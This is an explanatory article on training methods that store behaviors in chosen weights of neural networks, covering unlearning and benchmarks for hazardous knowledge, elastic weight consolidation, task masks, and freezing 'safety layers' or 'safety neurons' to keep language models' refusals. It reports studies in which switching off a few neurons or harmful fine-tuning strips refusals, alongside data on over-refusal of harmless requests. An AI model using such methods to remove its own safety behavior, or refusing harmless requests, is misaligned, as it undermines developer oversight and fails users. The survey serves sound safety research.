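# Training methods that store a behavior in chosen parameters of a neural network

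## How training spreads learning through a network, and how it can be directed

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training runs the function on examples and adjusts the weights to correct its errors, and ordinarily any example can change any weight. In some methods, the developer instead chooses certain weights in advance, called the designated parameters, and arranges for a particular behavior or body of knowledge to be stored in them. Most of this work is on language models, and most of the interest in it comes from safety. If all of a model's knowledge about making viruses more dangerous were stored in one known set of weights, the developer could delete that set. The developer could also preserve a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests while training the rest of the model, if that habit were stored in a known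 set of weights. Whether either is realistic depends on how training works and how far a developer can steer it.

### Weights, loss, gradient, update

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The calculation from input to output is the forward pass. A further formula, the loss, turns the output into a single number for how wrong it was. For a language model the loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that really came next. A backward pass, or backpropagation, then works out the gradient: for each weight, the direction and size of the change that would most reduce the loss on this example. (Strictly, the gradient points uphill, so the training program subtracts it.) The update moves every weight a small step accordingly:

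new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The program then takes the next batch of examples and repeats the cycle, over billions of tokens in the case of a large model.

Nothing in this procedure specifies where in the network something is learned. For example, a toy network has only two weights, a and b, and its output is (a + b) times its input. It has to learn to output 1 when the input is 1, so its loss is (a + b − 1)². If both weights start at 0, their gradients are equal, so they rise together and stop at 0.5 each. Other values, such as a = 1 and b = 0 or a = 7 and b = −6, would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the output. If the developer deletes a after training has set both weights to 0.5, the output falls to 0.5, and half of what the network learned remains. If the developer had blocked all updates to b from the beginning, a would have risen to 1 by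 itself, and deleting it would have removed everything the network had learned.

Real networks have billions of weights and many more ways to divide the work among them than the toy example. This freedom is largely why training succeeds at all. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described how units in the middle of a network come to represent useful features of a task, while the interactions among those units capture the task's regularities. Because nobody assigns the features to particular units, nobody knows after training which units hold what. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, treat this as a safety problem in its own right. Text also makes the spreading worse than the toy example suggests, because a virology paper also teaches English grammar and general chemistry, and its gradient adjusts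 the weights for all three at once.

### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the standard design for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how it processes text. The network first converts each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Each layer in turn computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own but carries information between all the layers. At the end, an unembedding step converts it into probabilities for the next token.

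Each block of the network contains attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head takes information from the stream of an earlier token and adds it to the stream of a later one. For example, a pronoun's stream can receive information about the name the pronoun refers to. The heads in a layer work in parallel and independently. The MLP consists of neurons and handles one token at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's stream, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies its own fixed pattern by the result, and adds the scaled pattern to the stream.

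Because everything enters the stream by addition, a developer can remove one head or neuron and the rest of the network will still run, with one term missing from a sum. That makes heads and neurons natural units to set aside for a purpose, but they are far from self-contained. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer network, about a hundred neurons have added to the stream for every dimension in it, so their signals overlap. A neuron set aside for virology uses the output of earlier general-purpose layers, and any later layer can use what it adds.

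Developers can also attach a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to an existing model and train those weights, usually while keeping the original ones frozen. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million weights, while a rank-16 LoRA adapter for it has about 131,000. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) raise the concern in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that such a small adapter may lack the capacity to learn as much as pretraining teaches.

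A mixture of experts has several parallel blocks, called experts, where an ordinary transformer has one MLP. A router picks which experts process each token. In the usual design, the router is trained with the rest of the network to lower the loss, so despite the name, an expert may not specialize in a recognizable topic such as law or medicine. To get an expert on virology, the developer has to replace or constrain the learned router, for instance by sending each document to an expert according to a label.

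### Four levers

A developer can try to control where a network stores what it learns by changing the weight updates, the penalty for changing a weight, the forward pass, or the trained network itself.

Control over updates means deciding which weights a given example may change. The tool is a mask, a set of multipliers that are usually 0 or 1:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

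Where the mask is 0, the weight gets no gradient from that example. If the mask is the same for every example during a stage of training, the weights masked with 0 are frozen. If it varies with the example, so that virology papers update one set of weights and everything else updates another, the method is a form of gradient routing. In either case, the forward pass can still use the whole network, so the weights being trained can build on what the others compute. Common optimizers, the programs that carry out the updates, keep a running average of past gradients, so a weight can keep changing for a while after its gradient has dropped to zero. Developers can prevent this by keeping a separate optimizer for each set of weights and pausing it when that set should stay fixed.

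Instead of forbidding a change, the developer can put a price on it. The training program adds a penalty to the loss that grows as a weight moves away from a value worth keeping:

total loss = loss on new data + strength × importance × (weight − old value)²

with one such penalty for each weight. Elastic weight consolidation is the best-known method of this type, and its main problem is how to estimate the importance. A penalty bends where a frozen weight would not, which is useful when old and new tasks need many of the same weights. For the same reason it guarantees less: if the new data pull hard enough, the weight moves.

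A developer can also control learning through the forward pass, by switching some weights off for an example. The output then no longer depends on those weights, so their gradient is zero and the example cannot train them. The effect on the other weights is at least as important. If the designated weights are present throughout training, the rest of the network comes to rely on them, and deleting them later damages abilities unrelated to the forgotten subject. Switching them off some of the time trains the rest of the network to work without them. For example, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, set the designated weights to zero whenever they train on data that the model should stay good at.

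The last lever is deletion, or ablation, in which the developer removes the designated weights or sets them to zero. If the developer releases only the reduced model, the deletion is permanent. A company that keeps the full model on its own servers can instead switch the weights on or off. Roland and colleagues, for example, propose giving vetted virologists a version with the virology weights and everyone else a version without them. Deletion is of little use without one of the other levers, because in an ordinarily trained model the developer would first have to find the weights responsible. Models pruned this way can relearn the deleted concept, and Cloud and colleagues suspect this is because those weights are hard to identify precisely.

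### Removing knowledge, and checking that it has gone

Research on removal divides the training data into two sets. The forget set is the data whose effect should be removable, and the retain set is the data on which the model must still perform well. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that this division is very uneven. The forget set is clearly defined, while the retain set is everything else the model knows. Nobody has listed all of that knowledge, so any test of retention can cover only a sample of it.

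Data filtering, the most direct way to keep a model ignorant of the forget set, removes that material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline for hazardous biology. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist. Documents with two or more such terms go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned to recognize the unwanted material, and the pipeline removes those that score above a threshold. Other methods are usually compared with a model trained on the filtered data because, if the labels are right, that model was trained from scratch without the forget set. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) formally defines ideal unlearning as leaving a model indistinguishable from one trained that way.

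Harmful text is often hard to separate from useful text in pretraining data. Shilov and colleagues give three reasons: good labels are expensive at that scale, harmful passages appear inside harmless documents, and many concepts have both harmful and beneficial uses. A developer who filters the data therefore has to let some dangerous text through or discard some useful text. Filtering also fixes one set of abilities per training run, so a developer who wants to offer five different sets has to train five models, as Roland and colleagues observe.

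Post-hoc unlearning starts at the other end, with a finished model, and trains it further in order to remove knowledge. The standard example is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. RMU works on activations, the numbers that flow through the network during a forward pass. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, picks one layer, and draws a random direction u that stays the same throughout. Training then minimizes a sum of two terms:

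forget loss = average over forget tokens of ‖h − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h is the activation of the changing model at the chosen layer, h₀ is the activation of the frozen copy for the same token, the double bars with the square denote squared distance, and c and α are numbers the developer sets. The forget term drives the activations on hazardous text toward one long, meaningless vector, which later layers cannot turn into a sensible answer. The retain term keeps the activations on harmless text where they were. In practice RMU changes the weights of only three layers. Li and colleagues concede that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

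The same work introduces the WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark to measure hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, written by experts. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions avoid truly dangerous information and instead cover its precursors, its components and related topics. A developer who wants to remove the knowledge wants the WMDP score to fall to about 25% while the score on a general test such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, stays the same. Li and colleagues note that a high WMDP score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A score near 25% can mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model no longer produces it when asked.

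Relearning tests are meant to tell these two apart. In the simplest version, the tester fine-tunes the treated model on forget data and counts the steps or examples needed to restore the old performance. A quick return suggests that the knowledge was still in the model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that the count means little by itself, because fine-tuning on the forget data also teaches the material afresh. One remedy is to fine-tune a model trained on filtered data in the same way and compare the results.

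Deeb and Roger propose another test, based on a strict definition of removal. Information about whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, for example, is gone only if the weights would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the true answer been 1949. (Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero.) They gather facts that cannot be inferred from one another, apply unlearning to all of them, fine-tune the model on some, and then ask it about the others. The fine-tuning cannot have taught the held-out facts, so any that come back were still in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same design, with 80% of the forget set for fine-tuning and 20% held out. The method suits dates better than skills, since training on one part of a skill usually helps with the rest.

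### Why removal and protection make different demands

When the aim is to remove a capability, only the network that remains after deletion matters, so the designated weights can be in any state. The remaining weights must perform well on everything except the forget set. The main risk is leakage, in which the remaining weights learn from the forget data, and the developer must prevent this during training. Entanglement, the overlap between what a wanted and an unwanted capability need, limits removal regardless of which weights the developer chooses. Roland and colleagues give the example of vaccine manufacture, which draws on some of the same knowledge as biological weapons.

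Protecting safe behavior is harder in at least one respect. The designated weights stay in the model and must keep producing the behavior through later training, which may be hostile, as when someone fine-tunes a model to stop it refusing, or only careless. Refusal is fragile because training a model to refuse leaves the underlying capability intact. Freezing the weights that produce the refusals is not enough, as the toy network shows. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0, with the safe behavior stored entirely in a. If a is frozen and the network is trained on new examples that call for an output of 0, the updates take b to −1, which cancels the behavior even though a has not changed. A method for protection therefore has to restrain the surrounding weights too, or make the safe behavior hard for them to cancel. A fair test has to check what the model does after further training, not only whether the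 protected weights are intact.

The two aims also differ in whom they can protect against. A capability that is truly absent from the weights is unavailable even to someone who downloads them, though that person can still try to train it back in. A frozen weight or a penalty is only a rule in the developer's training program. Someone with a copy of the weights can train without the rule or delete the safety weights, which is easier if their location is known. This kind of protection is therefore mostly useful for training that the developer runs or supervises, such as later stages of its own training or fine-tuning that customers do on its servers.

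## Elastic weight consolidation and task masks: protecting what was learned first

A network trained on one task and then on another usually forgets the first, often abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The loss for the second task doesn't measure performance on the first, so the updates change any weight that helps with the new examples, including weights the old task depends on. Training on both tasks together avoids the problem but requires keeping all the old data and training on it again. Elastic weight consolidation avoids this retraining by penalizing changes to the weights that matter for the old task, and task masks block such changes altogether. Both methods grew out of work on image recognition and video games. Researchers have since tried the penalty on the safety training of language models, where simpler methods have mostly done better.

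### A penalty scaled by importance

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Many settings of the weights perform a task equally well, so there is probably one close to the settings for task A that also solves task B. EWC acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back toward its value after training on task A, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to that task.

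The stiffness comes from a probabilistic argument. Let θ stand for all the weights, and treat training as a search for the most probable θ given the data. If the data for A and B are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss on B with its sign reversed. The second contains all the information about the weights from task A, so a developer who could write it down would no longer need A's data. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, but it has a simple shape near θ*, the weights at the end of training on A. Because θ* is a minimum, the slope there is zero, and the shape nearby depends mainly on the curvature. Huszár (2017) explains in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that keeping only the curvature means replacing p(θ | A) with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centered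 on θ*. The Gaussian is narrower in directions where A's loss rises more steeply.

For a network with a billion weights, the full curvature is a matrix with 10¹⁸ entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight, and estimates it with the Fisher information:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ*) / ∂θᵢ)²

Here x is an input from task A and y is an answer drawn from the network's own predictions. Fᵢ is large when a small change to weight i would noticeably change the probabilities of the network's answers. Backpropagation already supplies the gradients, so the estimate is cheap. With Fᵢ as the importance of each weight, the penalized loss for training on B becomes

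L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

In the strict derivation λ would be the number of examples in task A, but in practice the developer tunes it.

Suppose a network has two weights, both at 1 after task A, with F = 10 for the first and F = 0.1 for the second. Task B's loss is half the sum of the weights' squared distances from 3. With λ = 1, the total loss is lowest where each weight equals (3 + F) / (1 + F), so the first weight settles near 1.18 and the second near 2.82. Nearly all the change is in the weight that matters less to task A. According to the approximation, the loss on A rises by 0.33, compared with 20.2 if both weights had gone to 3.

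A uniform penalty would be worse for both tasks. If F were 5.05 for each weight, the average of the two values, both weights would stop at 1.33. The loss on A would rise by 0.55, and the loss on B would be 2.79 instead of 1.67. But even with the original F values, if task B's loss were 100 times as steep, the first weight would end at 2.82 despite its high F, and the loss on A would rise by more than 16.

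### Digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits. Each new task used the same images with the pixels shuffled in a new fixed order, so all the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With ordinary training, the error on the first task climbed steeply as soon as training on the second began. A uniform penalty reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the second task well. With EWC, the network learned three tasks in a row while staying good at the earlier ones, and its error grew only modestly over longer sequences. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

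EWC lets tasks share weights rather than giving each task its own region of the network. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher values for pairs of tasks, similar tasks relied on much the same weights throughout. Tasks with very different pixel shufflings used largely separate weights in the early layers but shared the later ones, where the network turns its features into one of the ten digits. Sharing weights is efficient, but it means that a developer cannot delete a set of weights to remove one task and nothing else.

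Shuffled digits may be an easy test for EWC. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting with hard attention to the task*, point out that many pixels in these images are close to zero, which makes the important weights unusually easy to identify. The Atari experiment was harder. One network had to learn ten games, playing each in long blocks and sometimes returning to it later. A score of 1 on a game meant human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned to play several games, though it fell short of ten separately trained networks. Besides EWC, it had a few weights and a separate short-term memory of recent play for each game, and a module that worked out which game was on.

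### What the importance estimates miss

To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a single game and added random noise to its weights. Noise that mostly spared the weights with high Fisher values did less damage than uniform noise, so the Fisher estimate gives some information about which weights matter. They then limited the noise to changes that should have had no effect according to the estimate, but the score fell as much as when the noise mostly spared the important weights. EWC was therefore leaving some weights free to change even though performance on the game depended on them.

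One problem with a diagonal estimate is that it treats each weight as if the others stayed fixed. In the toy network whose output is (a + b) times its input, with both weights at 0.5, raising both by a small amount δ increases the loss by 4δ². The diagonal estimate is only 2δ², so the penalty is too weak when changes add up. With a thousand interchangeable weights all raised by δ, the estimate would be a thousand times too small. If a rises and b falls by the same amount δ, the output does not change, but the estimate is still 2δ², so the penalty is too strong when changes cancel.

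How the Fisher information is calculated also affects how well EWC works. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several versions found in published code. The exact version uses every possible answer to each example. Another takes less compute because it uses only the correct answer. The version in popular software libraries also uses only the correct answer, but it squares the average gradient of a whole batch, after opposite gradients have canceled. On a sequence of five image tasks, the exact version reached 84.9% accuracy and the batch version 83.4%, against 69.5% without EWC. On an easier sequence the accuracies were almost equal, but the batch version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger, so a λ copied from someone else's work may give almost no protection. Even so, a rough estimate is much better than none. *Fishers for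 Free?* (2025) substitutes the squared gradients that the optimizer has already accumulated during training, which also worked significantly better than a uniform penalty.

More awkwardly, the estimate of a weight's importance shrinks as the network becomes more certain, as *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) shows. In the version that uses only correct answers, the importance of a weight leading to the right answer is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gives that answer. At p = 0.99, this factor is 0.0001. In the exact version, the factor is p(1 − p), or about 0.01. This is a hundred times larger, but it also goes to zero as p approaches 1. A behavior the network has learned very firmly can therefore get very little protection.

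A third task creates another problem. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a new penalty for each task, centered on the weights at the end of that task. Huszár objects that this counts the earliest data twice, because the weights at the end of task B are already a compromise with task A. In the worked example, the first weight reached 1.18 after task B. The combined evidence from both tasks is a single spring centered there, with a stiffness of 11 (10 from A and 1 from B). Two separate penalties, centered on 1 and 1.18, would pull the weight back to about 1.02 and undo most of the change made by task B. Huszár proposes a single penalty centered on the latest weights, with the Fisher values of all earlier tasks added together.

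Even then, the penalty for changing weights grows with every task. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) describes a variant that multiplies the older Fisher values by a decay factor each time, which frees capacity by gradually forgetting the oldest tasks. That would be a poor choice for a language model that had its safety training first and then went through many stages of fine-tuning.

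### Masks that reserve weights for a task

Masks replace these estimates with a firm allocation. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, began with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and proceeded as follows:

1. Set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero, and retrain the rest briefly to recover the lost accuracy.
2. Freeze the surviving weights permanently.
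3. Train the freed weights on a new task. The frozen ones still take part in the forward pass.
4. Prune the new task's weights in the same way, freeze the survivors, and go on to the next task.

A stored mask records which weights each task uses. To run an old task, the program switches off every weight added for later tasks, which restores the network exactly as it was when training on the old task ended.

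Mallya and Lazebnik used this method to add three recognition tasks, for bird species, car models and kinds of flowers. With 75% pruning at each step, the error rates were 25.0%, 15.8% and 9.8%, compared with 22.6%, 14.0% and 8.7% for separate networks. The combined model took up 595 megabytes instead of 2,173. The first pruning raised the error on ImageNet from 28.4% to 30.9%, but no later task changed it.

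Preserving earlier tasks exactly leaves fewer weights for later ones. In a version that began with 50% pruning, the network had about 67 million free weights after ImageNet, 50 million after the first added task and 37 million after the second. The error on the cars task rose from 16.0% when it was added first to 19.9% when it was added third.

Serrà and colleagues let training choose the allocation. In hard attention to the task (HAT), every unit of the network has a gate for each task, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the unit's output. The gates start each pass through the data half open, and the training program gradually forces them toward fully open or fully shut. An extra term in the loss discourages a task from claiming units that no earlier task has used. For later tasks, the gradient of the weight connecting unit j to unit i changes as follows:

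new gradient = [1 − min(aᵢ, aⱼ)] × gradient

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the highest gate values that the two units have had in any earlier task. If both are 1, the weight is frozen. If only one is 1, the weight can still change, because no earlier task had both units switched on and so none used the connection.

Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image datasets in random order. They scored forgetting on a scale where 0 means as good as training on all the tasks together and −1 means no better than guessing. After eight tasks, HAT scored −0.06, EWC −0.25 and ordinary training −0.66. But HAT also runs out of capacity. *AdaHAT* (2026) reports that HAT's performance drops drastically once a long sequence of tasks has used up the network, and proposes allowing small changes to the reserved weights. This improves results on long sequences but removes the firm guarantee that earlier tasks are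 protected.

A more basic limitation for safety is that PackNet and HAT both require the current task to be specified. This is easy with separate image datasets. But a harmful request can turn up in the middle of a coding session, so a developer cannot switch to a "refusal task" and turn off everything the model learned later. If the later weights stay on, they can cancel the refusals, as b canceled a in the toy network.

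### Protecting a language model's refusals

EWC does not need a task label when the model is in use, so it is the more natural choice for protecting refusals. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat safety training as task A and a customer's fine-tuning as task B. The company runs both stages, and the customer only supplies data. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They next fine-tuned the model on math problems, on judging whether movie reviews were positive, or on Python code. They then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely.

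They compared EWC with several other methods. Learning without forgetting penalizes changes to the model's final internal activations on the customer's own data. Dark experience replay mixes in a few hundred stored safety prompts, equal to 5% of the customer's data, and penalizes changes to the model's output scores on them. The results on harmless customer data, in percent, were:

| Method | Attack success after math / reviews / code | Score on math / reviews / code |
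|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 6.2 / 46.4 | 24.8 / 95.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 1.6 / 8.7 | 23.8 / 92.2 / 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 / 2.1 / 4.3 | 20.4 / 94.5 / 18.9 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.5 | 22.0 / 94.4 / 18.9 |

EWC did too little to preserve refusals through the math training, and it blocked more than half of the learning on code. Alssum and colleagues dropped it before their harder test, in which 10% of the customer's data was harmful requests with harmful answers. In that test, mixing ordinary safety examples into the fine-tuning data kept attack success after math training at 5.8%, compared with 76.7% without them. This was a far better result on poisoned data than EWC had achieved on clean data.

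Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) got similarly uneven results in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned three models on four harmless datasets, one after another, and averaged the attack success rate over the stages. EWC lowered this rate from 36.7% to 17.4% on Qwen2.5, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% on LLaMA-3.1 and from 16.6% to 14.1% on Qwen3. On a broader set of attacks against LLaMA-3.1, the success rate was slightly higher with EWC (31.0%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (27.8%), though the difference was within the variation between runs.

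Just training on a random sample of the examples lowered attack success to 31.9% on LLaMA-3.1 and 11.8% on Qwen3, below EWC on both models. Bach and colleagues' own method, which skips the examples with the largest gradients, reached 10.2%, 18.3% and 6.0% on the three models without any safety data. Attack success varied widely from stage to stage, so small differences between these averages mean little, but nothing in these results suggests that EWC is worth its added complexity on LLaMA-3.1 or Qwen3.

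Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about Fisher penalties. Their method, *AlignGuard-LoRA*, splits the update from a LoRA adapter into two parts. It heavily penalizes the part along the directions with the highest Fisher values and leaves the rest freer to learn the new task. Further penalties keep the two parts from overlapping. They report up to 50% less loss of safety behavior than with standard fine-tuning, and little or no loss on the new tasks. However, they define the Fisher information on the loss for the new task, which seems to identify the directions that matter for that task rather than for refusal. In response, they check that updates along those directions do damage refusals. Their main refusal test compares the method only with standard LoRA and full fine-tuning, which are weak baselines given how well safety data works. The test's safe prompts are also plain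 questions, such as who discovered penicillin, so it would be unlikely to detect a model that had begun to refuse borderline but harmless requests.

A likely reason EWC does so poorly on refusals is that it restrains the weights, while learning without forgetting restrains what the network computes with them. Neither method has access to safety data during fine-tuning, yet learning without forgetting did much better in Alssum and colleagues' tests on clean data, so the lack of safety data cannot fully explain EWC's results. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that constraining weights is not enough and that activations need constraints too. However, Bach and colleagues gained almost nothing from a penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities, and learning without forgetting collapsed when harmful examples made up 20% of the data, with attack success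 of 55.6%.

Another possible factor is that Fisher estimates assign little importance to the weights behind confident answers. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions begin with "I cannot provide information". If a model is nearly certain of such an opening, the gradients there are close to zero, so a Fisher estimate made from refusals would give little protection to the weights that produce it. None of these studies tested this directly.

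Adding safety data can also cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In *DataRx* (2026), more safety data generally lowered attack success and raised over-refusal. With one dataset, going beyond a small amount sometimes raised attack success again. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) compared two ways of using replayed safety prompts. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on three tasks in sequence and mixed 500 safety prompts into each. When they trained the model on the correct responses to those prompts, attack success ended 51.1 points below that of the original model, but over-refusal ended 53.4 points above it. When they only penalized changes to the original model's output scores on the same prompts, attack success fell by 5.4 points and over-refusal rose by 5.1. Training on correct responses is a new round of safety training.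 Matching the old outputs comes closer to preserving the original model's behavior, including any faults it had.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. On Mistral, training on correct responses shifted this direction more than matching the old outputs did, yet attacks on the resulting model succeeded less often. A model can therefore keep refusing while its internals change considerably. This is another reason to judge a method by the model's behavior, whether the method uses a Fisher penalty or freezes the layers or neurons associated with safety.

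## Freezing or separating the weights that carry safety behavior

A more direct approach than elastic weight consolidation is to find the weights that produce a finished model's refusals and freeze them before any further training. Researchers have been fairly successful at finding such weights. In several models, switching off less than 1% of the neurons stops most refusals. Freezing the weights has protected refusals much less reliably. Other researchers have put safety behavior in a separate component, or tried to stabilize the router in a mixture of experts.

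### A band of layers in the middle

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that a few consecutive layers in the middle of a model are crucial for telling malicious questions from ordinary ones. They located and froze these layers in four small chat models as follows:

1. Run pairs of questions through the model, some with two harmless questions and some with one harmless and one malicious question. At each layer, compare the two questions' activations at the last token by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The layers where the mixed pairs become clearly less similar than the harmless pairs give a first estimate of the band.
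2. Multiply the weights in that range by a number above 1. Count how many harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model now refuses, such as how to kill a process on a computer.
3. Add layers to the range one at a time and count again. Adding a layer that contributes to safety increases over-refusal. Adding an unrelated layer dilutes the effect, which marks the edge of the band.
4. Fine-tune the model with the band frozen.

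The band runs from layer 6 to layer 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, both of which have 32 layers. The gap between the two kinds of pair seems to appear only after safety training, since the pretrained versions of the models did not show it. Models fine-tuned with the band frozen gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned models, and did about as well on their new tasks. In slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Baek cautions that the study covered few models, used a small private dataset of 721 items, and did not test strong and varied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

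An early test by other researchers found a limited benefit. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) describes training Llama-2-7B-Chat to accept images, which badly weakened its refusals. Freezing layers 6 to 14 during this training lowered the share of harmful text requests that the model answered from 58.6% to 41.3%, while freezing the layers before or after them raised it slightly. For requests with images, freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered the share only from 97.3% to 91.5%.

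### Safety neurons

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, searched at a finer scale. They count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, so the attention heads have neurons too. For each harmful query and each neuron, they calculate

importance = ‖h without the neuron − h‖

where h is the layer's output and the double bars denote distance. A safety neuron is one whose importance exceeds a threshold for every harmful query in the collection.

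These neurons made up less than 1% of the parameters. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of them were in the attention heads. Switching off about 0.5% of that model's neurons raised the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it only to 6.0%. Average scores on general knowledge and math fell slightly, from 36.5 to 34.8.

Zhao and colleagues then used the neurons for safety training. Their method, SN-Tune, sets the gradients of all other neurons to zero and makes one pass through 50 examples of refusals. It therefore freezes everything except the safety weights, the reverse of freezing a safety band. Average attack success over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak fell from 65.5% to 2.0% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 93.5% to 3.0% on Vicuna-13B, with no loss of general ability. But in a test on the base version of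 Llama-2-7B, ten passes reduced both attack success and general ability to zero, leaving a model that could not answer any requests, harmful or harmless.

SN-Tune did little to preserve refusals through later fine-tuning. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on math problems, attack success rose from zero to 38.0%, almost as high as the 41.0% without SN-Tune. They suspected that many safety neurons also process ordinary text, so learning math changes them. They therefore identified the neurons that matter for Wikipedia text and limited safety training to the safety neurons outside that group. After the same math training, attack success was 26.0% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. On Mistral-7B it was 41.0%, compared with 79.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 36.0% before any fine-tuning. Both models learned the math about as well as before. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining damage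 to a shortage of neurons used only for safety. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports a similar problem, a large overlap between the neurons behind safety and those behind helpfulness.

Protecting the safety neurons for one language may also leave safety behavior in other languages unprotected. Zhao and colleagues compared the safety neurons for English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and found that the overlap between any two languages was typically below 30%.

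More recent work uses safety neurons to repair a model after fine-tuning. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a simple classifier on each layer's activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They select the MLP neurons to which the classifier gives unusually large weights, and group neurons that respond to similar prompts. They then train one shared update for each group and freeze everything else. On text-only models, average attack success fell from 44.5% to 1.1%, with about 400,000 trained parameters per model. They also reused the neurons found in the original models for ten fine-tuned variants, where attack success fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) applies a similar idea inside LoRA adapters, masking the gradients of neurons unrelated to safety.

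NeST makes models about as safe as full fine-tuning on safety data does, but not clearly safer, while using far fewer resources. Its success is therefore only weak evidence that the selected neurons are where refusal is stored. Different searches also point to different locations. Zhao and colleagues found safety neurons mainly in attention heads, while NeST selects only MLP neurons and still works. Several different small sets of weights may be able to restore refusals when trained on the right examples.

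### Fine-tuning around the frozen weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that freezing the weights they had identified as safety-critical did not reliably preserve safety during later fine-tuning. This is compatible with the large effects of switching neurons off. If refusals disappear when certain weights are removed, the model needs those weights to refuse. Freezing them works only if keeping them is also enough for the model to refuse, however the other weights change, and in the toy network with two weights it was not.

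Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, measured how much harmful data a freeze can withstand. They fine-tuned six chat models until the models stopped refusing. They then replaced each damaged model's activations with the original model's, one layer at a time, to find the shallowest layer from which refusals returned. Finally, they froze every layer up to that depth in the original model and repeated the harmful fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, this meant freezing 18 of 32 layers.

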